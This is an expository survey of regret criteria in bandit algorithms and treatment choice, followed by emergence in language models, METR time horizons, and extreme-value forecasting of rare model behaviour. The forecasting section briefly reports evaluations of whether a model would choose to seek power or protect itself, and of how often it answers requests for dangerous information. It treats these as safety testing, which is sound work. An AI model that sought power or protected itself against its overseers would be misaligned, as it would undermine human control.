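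UCB comes close to this limit if its bonus depends on δ, with regret of order √(KT log(T/δ)). Like the median of means, it must then be tuned separately for each confidence level. The light-tailed algorithm of Simchi-Levi and colleagues uses one setting for all levels. For every δ, its regret is at most of order √(KT) · log(T/δ)/√(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound grows linearly with log(1/δ), while UCB's grows with the square root. For very small δ, a single algorithm whose worst-case expected regret is of order √T can't avoid linear growth, because the probability that its regret exceeds x can't fall much faster than e^(−x/√T).

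### Low-risk regret and low-risk rewards

All these results define the best option by its mean reward, and only the spread of regret across runs changes. Other bandit algorithms define the best option by the CVaR, a quantile, or the mean and variance of its rewards. The two aims can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose option A pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, while option B always pays 3.

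| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average over the worst tenth of rewards | −50 | 3 | B |
| Mean minus a hundredth of the variance | 0.76 | 3 | B |

A light-tailed algorithm protects against an unlucky run. It settles on A in nearly every run, and then loses 50 in about a tenth of the rounds. An algorithm that ranks options by CVaR protects against unlucky rewards within a run, so it settles on B, which adds 1 per round to its ordinary regret.

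The right kind of protection depends on who receives the rewards. An investor who collects the total payoff earns less from A than from B about 4% of the time over 1,000 rounds, and less than once in ten million times over 10,000 rounds. The investor should prefer A, and worry mainly about the algorithm getting stuck on B. If each round is a different patient, other patients' gains don't compensate the one who loses 50, so B may be the better option. An algorithm that looks for B can also have an unlucky start, so its regret under CVaR should be checked across runs too.

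## What changes when regret is squared, measured against a target or averaged geometrically?

After a clinical trial, a health service has to decide what fraction x of patients will get the new treatment. Let τ be the new treatment's true average benefit over the old one, which is negative if the new treatment is worse. The service's regret per patient is (1 − x)τ when τ is positive and x|τ| when τ is negative. The service chooses x using the trial data, so its regret varies over the training draw.

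### Squared regret

The usual criterion averages regret over trials and takes the worst case over all values of τ. For a normally distributed estimate, the best rule under this criterion treats everyone if the estimated benefit is positive and no one if it is negative. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object that this rule is too sensitive to chance. Suppose a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and the old treatment as 0. After 100 successes and 99 failures, the rule treats everyone, but if one success had been a failure, it would treat no one.

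They propose averaging the square of regret. For any random quantity X, E[X²] is the square of the mean plus the variance, so if two rules have the same average regret, the one whose regret varies more from trial to trial scores worse. Let t be the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. The rule with the lowest worst-case mean squared regret treats the fraction

x = e^(2.46t)/(1 + e^(2.46t)).

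The rule treats 77% of patients when t = 0.5 and 99% when t = 2. In the trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, t is only 0.07, so the rule treats 54%. Changing one success to a failure lowers this to 46%.

If the true benefit is 1 and the trial's estimate has a standard error of 1, the estimate will be below zero 16% of the time.

| | All or nothing | Fractional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.159 | 0.208 |
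| Mean squared regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Chance of a regret above 0.95 | 16% | 1.4% |

The fractional rule has a higher mean regret because it withholds the treatment from some patients even after most favorable trials, but it rarely withholds the treatment from nearly everyone. The variance accounts for 0.134 of the all-or-nothing rule's mean squared regret and 0.070 of the fractional rule's.

### Why the best fraction is a probability

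Suppose the benefit is either a or −a, and after the trial the service believes it is a with probability π. Treating a fraction x gives an expected regret of

a · [π(1 − x) + (1 − π)x].

This is a straight line in x, so the best choice is 0 or 1 unless π is exactly one half. The expected squared regret is

a² · [π(1 − x)² + (1 − π)x²],

which is lowest at x = π. The service should therefore treat a fraction of patients equal to the probability that the treatment works. If both values of the benefit were equally likely before the trial and we measure a in standard errors, Bayes' rule gives π = e^(2at)/(1 + e^(2at)). Kitagawa and colleagues prove that the hardest case for any rule has a ≈ 1.23, which gives the 2.46 in the formula.

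Thompson sampling matches probabilities in the same way, which helps a bandit algorithm learn. The health service makes only one decision and learns nothing afterward, so it splits the population only to avoid large regrets.

The best fraction of patients to treat depends on what was believed before the trial. If all values of τ were equally plausible, the best rule would give more weight to large effects, because they cause larger squared regrets. At t = 0.84, the probability that the treatment works would be 80%, but this rule would treat 94% of patients, compared with 89% under the minimax rule.

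Suppose an all-or-nothing rule is changed to treat 1% of patients when it would have treated no one, and 99% when it would have treated everyone. The change adds a tiny squared regret to each right decision and removes about 2% of the squared regret from each wrong one, so it lowers average squared regret whenever the chance of a wrong decision is above about 0.5%. For a range of distributions with bounded effects, Kitagawa and colleagues prove that when regret is raised to any power above 1, not only 2, and then averaged, every rule with an all-or-nothing cut-off does worse than some fractional rule, whatever the true effect.

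### Objections to treating a fraction

Treating 54% of apparently identical patients leaves it to chance who gets the better option. Kitagawa and colleagues acknowledge that planners often prefer all-or-nothing rules, but argue that these rules waste data. To guarantee the same worst-case mean squared regret, a planner who follows the sign of the estimate needs 38% more observations than one who uses the fractional rule. A planner who treats everyone only if the result is statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level needs about 12 times as many.

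These figures depend on squared regret being the right criterion. Worst-case mean regret is about 0.21 standard errors for the fractional rule and 0.17 for the all-or-nothing rule, so the fractional rule would need about 50% more data to match the all-or-nothing rule.

Another objection is that a planner who fears bad outcomes should give extra weight to low welfare, not to large regrets. Squared regret treats a drop in survival from 90% to 80% the same as a drop from 20% to 10%. Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov had already studied a planner who averages a curved function of welfare, which also leads to fractional rules. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that no such function reproduces mean squared regret. They defend their criterion as easier to solve and cite Takashi Hayashi's axioms for a regret-averse decision maker.

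Some decisions can't be split, such as whether to build a bridge. A fraction of 77% could then only mean a weighted coin toss, and the regret would be either zero or the full amount. Averaging the squared regret over the coin toss gives a² · [π(1 − x) + (1 − π)x], which is again linear in x, so an intermediate x no longer has an advantage. The argument for fractional treatment therefore applies only when the planner can divide a population and cares about its average outcome.

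Kitagawa and colleagues also suggest that researchers could report the fraction in place of a p-value, as a measure of how strongly the data favor the treatment. A planner who uses the fraction to split the population also gets further data on the effect by comparing the two groups.

### When the trial population differs from the patients

Volunteers in a trial may respond differently from the patients who later get the treatment. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, assume that the two average effects differ by at most a known amount k. The best fraction to treat has the same form, with a smaller number in place of 1.23. It moves closer to one half as k grows, so a planner who assumes a larger k gives the apparently worse option to more patients.

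The best rule under mean regret is all-or-nothing until k is large enough relative to the standard error, and fractional after that, whereas the best rule under mean squared regret is fractional for every k.

### Choosing a treatment by a quantile of outcomes

A school system may care more about its weakest pupils than about the average, and so choose a teaching method by the 10% quantile of test scores. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2023, revised January 2026), Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov look for the rule with the lowest worst-case regret when the goal is a quantile of an outcome between 0 and 1, where higher is better. They take the quantile over the combined randomness of the trial, the assignment and the outcome.

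If the trial tests both options, every rule, even one that ignores the data, has a worst-case regret of 1, the highest possible. Suppose the goal is the median outcome, option A always fails (outcome 0), and option B succeeds (outcome 1) 51% of the time. The median outcome is 0 under A and 1 under B. A rule that picks B after 95% of trials succeeds 0.95 · 51% ≈ 48% of the time, so its median outcome is 0 and its regret is 1.

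More data would help in this example, but not in the worst case. A trial of any size may produce no successes for either option, and the rule must then have some chance of picking at least one of them, say A. If A always fails and B's success rate is barely above one half, such trials happen with positive probability, and they are enough to pull the pooled median down to 0.

This happens because a quantile can jump when the probabilities change slightly. Taking the median separately for each trial and then averaging the regrets over trials would avoid the jump. The rule that picks B after 95% of trials would then have a regret of 0.05. Guggenberger and colleagues discuss this alternative, but consider the pooled criterion natural for someone making a single choice for themselves, such as booking a hotel based on a few ratings.

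If the old option's quantile q is already known and the trial tests only the new one, a rule that ignores the data minimizes worst-case regret. Never switching has a worst-case regret of 1 − q, because the new option's quantile could be as high as 1. Always switching has a worst-case regret of q, because that quantile could be 0. No rule that uses the trial data has a lower worst-case regret than the better of these two. When q is exactly 1/2, all rules have the same worst-case regret.

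Rules that tie on worst-case regret can differ greatly in average regret. Guggenberger and colleagues simulated 30 observations from each of 18,564 distributions for the new option. In one setting, where the old option's 10% quantile was known to be 1/2, average regret over these distributions ranged from 0 to 0.43 across four rules, and the rule that followed the data had the highest. That rule averaged 0.06 when the old option had a different distribution with the same quantile.

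For trials that test both options, the researchers suggest choosing a rule that is minimax for the mean outcome. All rules have the same worst case under the quantile criterion, so this choice does not worsen it.

### Regret against a target

People often need an option that is good enough rather than the best one. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon named this satisficing. An engineer tuning a web service, for example, may have to make sure that 99% of requests get an answer in time, and gain little from 99.9%. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, study bandit algorithms for such goals. If S is the target and rₜ the mean reward of the option picked in round t, satisficing regret is

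Σ max(S − rₜ, 0).

Rounds that exceed the target add nothing, and they can't make up for rounds that fall short.

Suppose two options have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and the target is 0.8. The UCB rule of the previous section keeps returning to the worse option because it can never rule out that this option is the better one. Each return adds 0.1 to satisficing regret, so the total grows without limit, though only logarithmically with the length of the run.

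An algorithm with a target mean of 0.8 can stop exploring once it has good evidence that an option's mean is above 0.8, even if another option might be better. If it is right about that option, it incurs no more satisficing regret, so its expected total can stay below a fixed number however long it runs.

### The SELECT algorithm

SELECT, the algorithm of Feng and colleagues, searches for such an option with the help of an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB. It works in stages. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite number of options, stage i goes like this:

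1. Run the ordinary algorithm from scratch for 4ⁱ rounds.
2. Choose one of those rounds at random, and take the option picked in it as the candidate.
3. Try the candidate 4ⁱ times.
4. Compute the candidate's average reward minus √(4 log n/n), where n is the number of tries since step 3 began. As long as the result is at least S, keep picking the candidate and updating the result. When it falls below S, go to stage i + 1.

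Because of the random choice in step 2, the candidate's mean is on average below the best mean by the ordinary algorithm's regret per round. With K options, this gap is at most of order √(K/4ⁱ), ignoring logarithms, a bound that halves from one stage to the next.

If a candidate's true mean is even slightly below the target S, its average after n tries passes the test in step 4 with probability at most n⁻⁸, so the algorithm usually drops it right after step 3. The test also rejects acceptable candidates when there are too few data. With a target of 0.8, an option with a mean of 0.9 nearly always fails until stage 6, when 4,096 forced tries reduce the subtracted term to 0.09. About 2,700 rounds pass before stage 6 begins.

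The regret in stage i is at most of order 2ⁱ, because the 4ⁱ rounds of steps 1 and 3 each have an average shortfall of order 1/2ⁱ. From some stage on, each stage has at most a 1/4 chance of ending. With each later stage, the bound on regret doubles and the chance of reaching the stage falls to at most a quarter of what it was, so the bound on the stage's contribution to expected regret halves. Total expected regret is therefore finite even for an infinite run.

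### How much regret a target allows

The size of that number depends on the margin, the amount by which the best mean reward exceeds the target. Up to logarithmic factors, SELECT's expected satisficing regret is at most

the smaller of K/margin and √(KT).

If the best mean is 0.9, raising the target from 0.8 to 0.85 doubles the first term.

Feng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, any margin below 1/20 and any run of at least K/margin² rounds, the expected satisficing regret is at least of order K/margin on some problem with that margin.

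Earlier algorithms had bounds that grew with the inverse of a different gap, between the target and the best option that misses it. When options form a continuous range, such as all possible prices for a product, some miss the target by arbitrarily little, so this gap is zero and the bounds are infinite. SELECT's bound doesn't involve this gap. If there is a limit on how fast the mean reward can change across d continuous settings, SELECT's regret is of order 1/margin^(d+1), and Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. At a margin of 0.1, each additional setting multiplies this regret by ten.

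When the target equals the best mean, the margin is zero and only the √(KT) term applies. For a finite number of options, a modified version of SELECT also drops a candidate early if the data show that it misses the target. This version's regret is at most of order K divided by the larger of the two gaps.

If the target can't be reached, satisficing regret grows every round, whatever the algorithm does. With a target of 0.8 and a best mean of 0.7, it is at least 0.1 per round, or 10,000 over 100,000 rounds. Feng and colleagues therefore measure ordinary regret in this case. They prove that SELECT's ordinary regret is of the same order as the ordinary algorithm's worst-case guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, so the user doesn't have to know in advance whether the target can be reached.

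When the target is attainable, satisficing regret doesn't measure how much more reward a better option would have earned. If an option with a mean of 0.8 meets the target, an algorithm that settles on it has no further satisficing regret, but if another option has a mean of 0.9, the algorithm loses 10,000 in reward over 100,000 rounds. In simulations, including one that set prices using avocado sales data, SELECT's satisficing regret leveled off as the theory predicts.

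### Rare large shortfalls

SELECT can still get stuck on a bad candidate. Feng and colleagues prove that in some problems with two options, the chance of a satisficing regret above T/14 is at least e^(−2 log² T)/4, so the tail is heavy in the sense of the previous section. This lower bound is only about 10⁻⁷⁴ for T = 10,000, which gives little reason for concern, though the actual chance could be larger.

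Their second algorithm, SELECT-LITE, uses stages that grow more slowly and a stricter test. Its tail is provably light, and its expected satisficing regret remains bounded. This combination is impossible with ordinary regret, as the previous section showed.

If the user sets the algorithm to a tail of the form e^(−√x), the guaranteed tail bound begins to fall only at regrets of order 1/margin⁸, ignoring logarithms, which is 100 million at a margin of 0.1. In the simulations, SELECT-LITE already had a thinner tail than SELECT at much smaller regrets, with a similar average.

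### Geometric and power means

If each round of a bandit problem is a different patient, the total reward doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. Nash regret replaces the ordinary average over rounds with the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare. With μ\* as the best option's mean reward and xₜ as the expected reward in round t, it is

μ\* − (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)^(1/T).

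p-mean regret replaces the geometric mean with the power mean ((1/T) Σ xₜᵖ)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest xₜ.

Suppose the best option has a mean reward of 1, and three algorithms each treat ten patients. Each algorithm's average expected reward is 0.8.

| Expected rewards | Ordinary average regret | Nash regret | p = −1 | Lowest reward only |
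|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 for eight, 0 for two | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single patient with an expected reward of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so the zero point can't be arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward in the table leaves the ordinary regrets unchanged but lowers the last algorithm's Nash regret from 1 to 0.26. Mean rewards must also be nonnegative, an assumption Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury defend for medical trials by arguing that researchers screen out treatments that do harm on average.

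Nash regret protects patients from an unlucky position in the sequence but not from an unlucky run of the algorithm, because the expected reward xₜ is already an average over runs. If an algorithm gives every patient the best option, with reward 1, in 99% of runs and a useless one, with reward 0, in the remaining 1%, then xₜ is 0.99 for every patient and the Nash regret is only 0.01.

### Why exploration has to be random

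An algorithm has to try options it knows nothing about, and trying them in a fixed order can make its Nash regret very large. Barman and colleagues, who introduced Nash regret in 2023, give an example in which one option has a mean reward of 1 and the other has a mean of (2e)^(−T), which is nearly zero. If UCB tries the second option first, that one round multiplies the geometric mean by 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18. The Nash regret is then at least 1 − 1/(2e) ≈ 0.82, no matter how long the run is or how well the algorithm does afterward.

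Picking at random solves this. With two options, the first patient gets each with probability 1/2, so their expected reward is about 0.5. That round multiplies the geometric mean by 0.5^(1/T), which is close to 1 for large T. With K options, random picks give each patient an expected reward of at least μ\*/K.

The regret from random exploration rises quickly as p falls. Suppose an algorithm picks at random between options with means 1 and 0 for 100 rounds, then picks the better one for 9,900 rounds.

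| p | 1 | 0 (Nash) | −1 | −5 | −10 | Minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 21% | 50% |

In the last column the regret can never shrink, because the first patient always arrives before the algorithm knows anything.

### UCB after a random start

Barman and colleagues concluded that UCB wasn't suitable for Nash regret and designed a special bonus that required rewards between 0 and 1. A later method by Krishna and colleagues used UCB but assumed that every option's mean was at least of order √K/T^(1/4), which excludes the example above.

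Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, found that ordinary UCB works without these assumptions if the random phase lasts long enough. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, has two phases:

1. Try all K options once in random order, then again in a new random order, and so on. Stop when some option's average reward is clearly above zero and its number of tries n exceeds 192σ² log T/(average − 2√(2σ² log T/n))², where σ describes the noise in the rewards.
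2. Run UCB for the remaining rounds, starting from the data already collected.

For p below −1, the threshold in the first phase is p² times as high.

The stopping rule makes the random phase last about Kσ² log T/μ\*² rounds, up to a constant. If it lasts for n₀ rounds, each with an expected reward of at least μ\*/K, it lowers the geometric mean by at most a factor of K^(−n₀/T), which costs at most μ\* · n₀ · log K/T. Substituting n₀ gives a cost of order A²/μ\*, where A = σ√(K log T log K/T). Nash regret also can't exceed μ\*. The smaller of μ\* and A²/μ\* is never more than A, so the cost of the random phase is at most of order A for every μ\*. UCB's regret in the second phase is no larger, so the Nash regret of the whole run is of order

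σ√(K log T log K/T).

In the worst case, ordinary regret per round is at least of order √(K/T). Nash regret is always at least as high as ordinary regret because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. UCB with a random start is therefore optimal for Nash regret up to logarithmic factors, and the same holds for all p between 0 and 1.

The constants are large. With two options, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the random phase takes about 1,900 rounds if the best mean is 1, and about 190,000, nearly a fifth of the run, if it is 0.1.

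For negative p, the bound is of order σ · K^((|p|+1)/2) · √(log T/T), multiplied by |p| if p is below −1. With ten options and p = −5, it falls below 1 only after more than 25 million rounds, even if σ = 1 and we ignore logarithms and constants.

Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, apply the same two phases to problems in which each option is a list of d numbers and the mean reward is an unknown weighted sum of them. There may be infinitely many options, so picking one uniformly at random no longer guarantees a fixed fraction of the best mean reward. In each round of the random phase, the algorithm flips a fair coin to choose between an option that is informative about the weights and a draw from at most d + 1 options whose average reward is at least μ\*/(d + 1). The Nash regret is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, which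 matches the known lower bound and improves on an earlier method whose regret grew like d^(5/4).

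## What do threshold and tail criteria reveal about language models?

Thresholds and tails also matter in testing and training language models, which write text one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Many benchmarks, the standard tests for these models, award a point only if every token of an answer is right. The threshold is zero wrong tokens, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense.

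### Exact answers and sudden jumps

Suppose the right answer has 20 tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes six of the ten wrong tokens expected in a 20-token answer but barely changes the chance that the whole answer is correct. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two wrong tokens and raises that chance from 12% to 82%. These figures rely on the strong assumption that token errors are independent. At 0.90 per token, the chance of a fully correct answer could be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly two errors, to 90%, if one answer in ten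 contains all the errors.

In 2022, researchers reported that large language models have "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from those smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these abilities appear to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. In their mathematical model, the average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, like (N/c)^(−a), where c and a are positive constants. The chance that one token is right is then e^(−(N/c)^(−a)), and the chance that L tokens are all right is that probability raised to the power L. For large L, the chance of getting every token right stays near zero over a wide range of N and then climbs steeply.

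Researchers tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic. When they counted only exact answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit results seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. More test questions also showed that the small models' exact accuracy was above chance, which earlier tests had been too short to detect.

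On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities labeled emergent appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match with the right text, and the other gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct. Replacing the multiple-choice score with the Brier score removed the jumps in performance in the LaMDA family of models.

Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from one with a wrong digit, so the jump in usefulness is real for that person. The argument undermines the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump.

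### Jumps that remain under graded scores

Some abrupt improvements appear in continuous measures as well as in accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, such as average word length, changed abruptly at the same time.

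*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes many sudden jumps in capability to random variation between training runs. Suppose 30% of training runs learn a skill at one model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after. A developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see failure, failure and success. This looks like a sudden jump, although the chance of success rose by 15 percentage points each time.

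Researchers trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a graded score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. One change was truly abrupt, because no run below a minimum size (three layers in one series) learned the skill.

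Zhao and colleagues tested a larger model by erasing part of Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, and retraining it 80 times on a mix of news and MMLU exam questions. When 10% of the mix was exam questions, some runs scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, and the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. At 5%, most runs failed, and above 20%, none did. Loss on the correct answers also split into two clusters. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, so it is unclear how often training runs of the largest models split like this.

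*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone calls an ability emergent, including using a graded score, changing the prompts, separating easy from hard cases, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

### Forecasting a score that is still zero

A graded score isn't always available, and developers often want to predict the pass-or-fail score itself. But if every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) solves this by making the questions easier in small steps, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. With enough help, even small models answer some questions correctly.

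Accuracy then rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to all the results, in which a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying computing power by a fixed factor. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

One test used Delphi, a family of models whose training took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. The method predicted the largest model's score on school math problems, 25.9%, to within 3 points, using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. The prediction from a curve fitted to the scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard method. The main results leave out cases in which all of a family's models scored zero, or all scored above zero.

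The method needs worked solutions, and the Delphi forecast also needed a stronger model that had seen them. But the method shows that a flat line at zero can hide a predictable trend. If random variation between training runs determines whether a model learns a skill, though, a smooth curve can predict only the typical result. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over three training runs for all but the largest Delphi models.

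### Success in every run

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. This is a concern with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents are usually scored by their average success rate over tasks and runs, but someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day may care more about the chance that, say, five runs all succeed.

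Here are three agents that each succeed in 80% of runs overall:

| | 80% on every task | 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 100% on four tasks in five, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All five runs succeed | 33% | 54% | 80% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 99.97% | 99.5% | 80% |

If an agent's success rate on a task is p, it succeeds in all five runs with probability p⁵ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The first curve bends upward and the second downward, so for a given average, uneven success rates across tasks raise the share of tasks with five successes and lower the share with at least one. The third agent is the best choice for a user who can't check its work, and the first agent is best for a user who can easily test five attempts and keep one that passes.

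Raising the measured success rate on a task to the fifth power overstates, on average, the chance that five runs all succeed. With eight runs and a true success rate of 0.8, this method gives 0.43 on average, while the true chance is 0.33. A better estimate is the share of all groups of five among the eight runs that contain only successes, which on average equals exactly p⁵, where p is the true success rate. If seven of the eight runs succeed, 21 of the 56 groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.375, compared with 0.51 from the first method.

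### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the length for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

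According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes about eight attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. On this curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a human time t are (h/t)^s, where h is the 50% horizon and s describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1, which is h/4^(1/s).

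In February 2026, the estimates for an older and a newer model were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |

The 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold, so progress looks smaller to someone who needs reliability. For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that s is about 0.53. The same curve gives a 90% horizon of 14 minutes and a 99% horizon of 9 seconds. The 99% figure probably reflects the assumed curve more than the model.

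An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour has an 80% success rate on one-hour tasks, averaged over tasks and attempts, but its success rate on individual tasks may be higher or lower. All three agents in the previous table could therefore have the same 80% horizon. The chance that five attempts at the same one-hour task all succeed could be anything from 33% to 80%.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered some estimates by 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contain few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Stronger models have come out since. Kinniment, Shetty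 and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

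Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how human time translates into difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

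### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send it billions. If the model passes them all, the test rules out only fairly common failures. As an earlier section showed, certifying a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 cases, unless the developer makes assumptions about the tail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such an assumption, and they also get more information out of each query. Instead of noting whether one response was bad, they estimate the query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may have a p of one in a million or one in ten. The forecast then works like this:

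1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate p for each query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens or by sampling many responses.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, compute the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares.
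5. To forecast the worst of n queries, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest values. For many distributions, the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially with the score, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line.

This means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so one query in 10,000 should have a p above 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%. One in 100,000 should have a p above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%.

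Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p among all queries after release, the share of queries whose p exceeds a limit, and the chance that at least one response shows the behavior if every query gets one response. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behavior. With 100,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, it is about 63%.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others, or 500,000 for the third quantity, where they reused queries. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all test queries. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power or protect itself in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000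 sets of standing instructions. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a limit, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of queries above a limit, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
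| Chance of at least one bad response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a bad choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The baseline got worse with more data in the second and third rows, which suggests that the normal distribution is the wrong shape for the tail. Most of the baseline's data come from ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones.

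A minority of bad misses raises the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline's in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a program can compute quickly. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful harmful content. The forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.17 on average and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 75% of the time.

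The method fits its line to only ten scores, so another test sample can give quite a different line. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The forecasts assume that queries after release resemble the test queries, but an attacker who sees a refusal will try something else. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond the evidence.

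### Working up to rare behavior in steps

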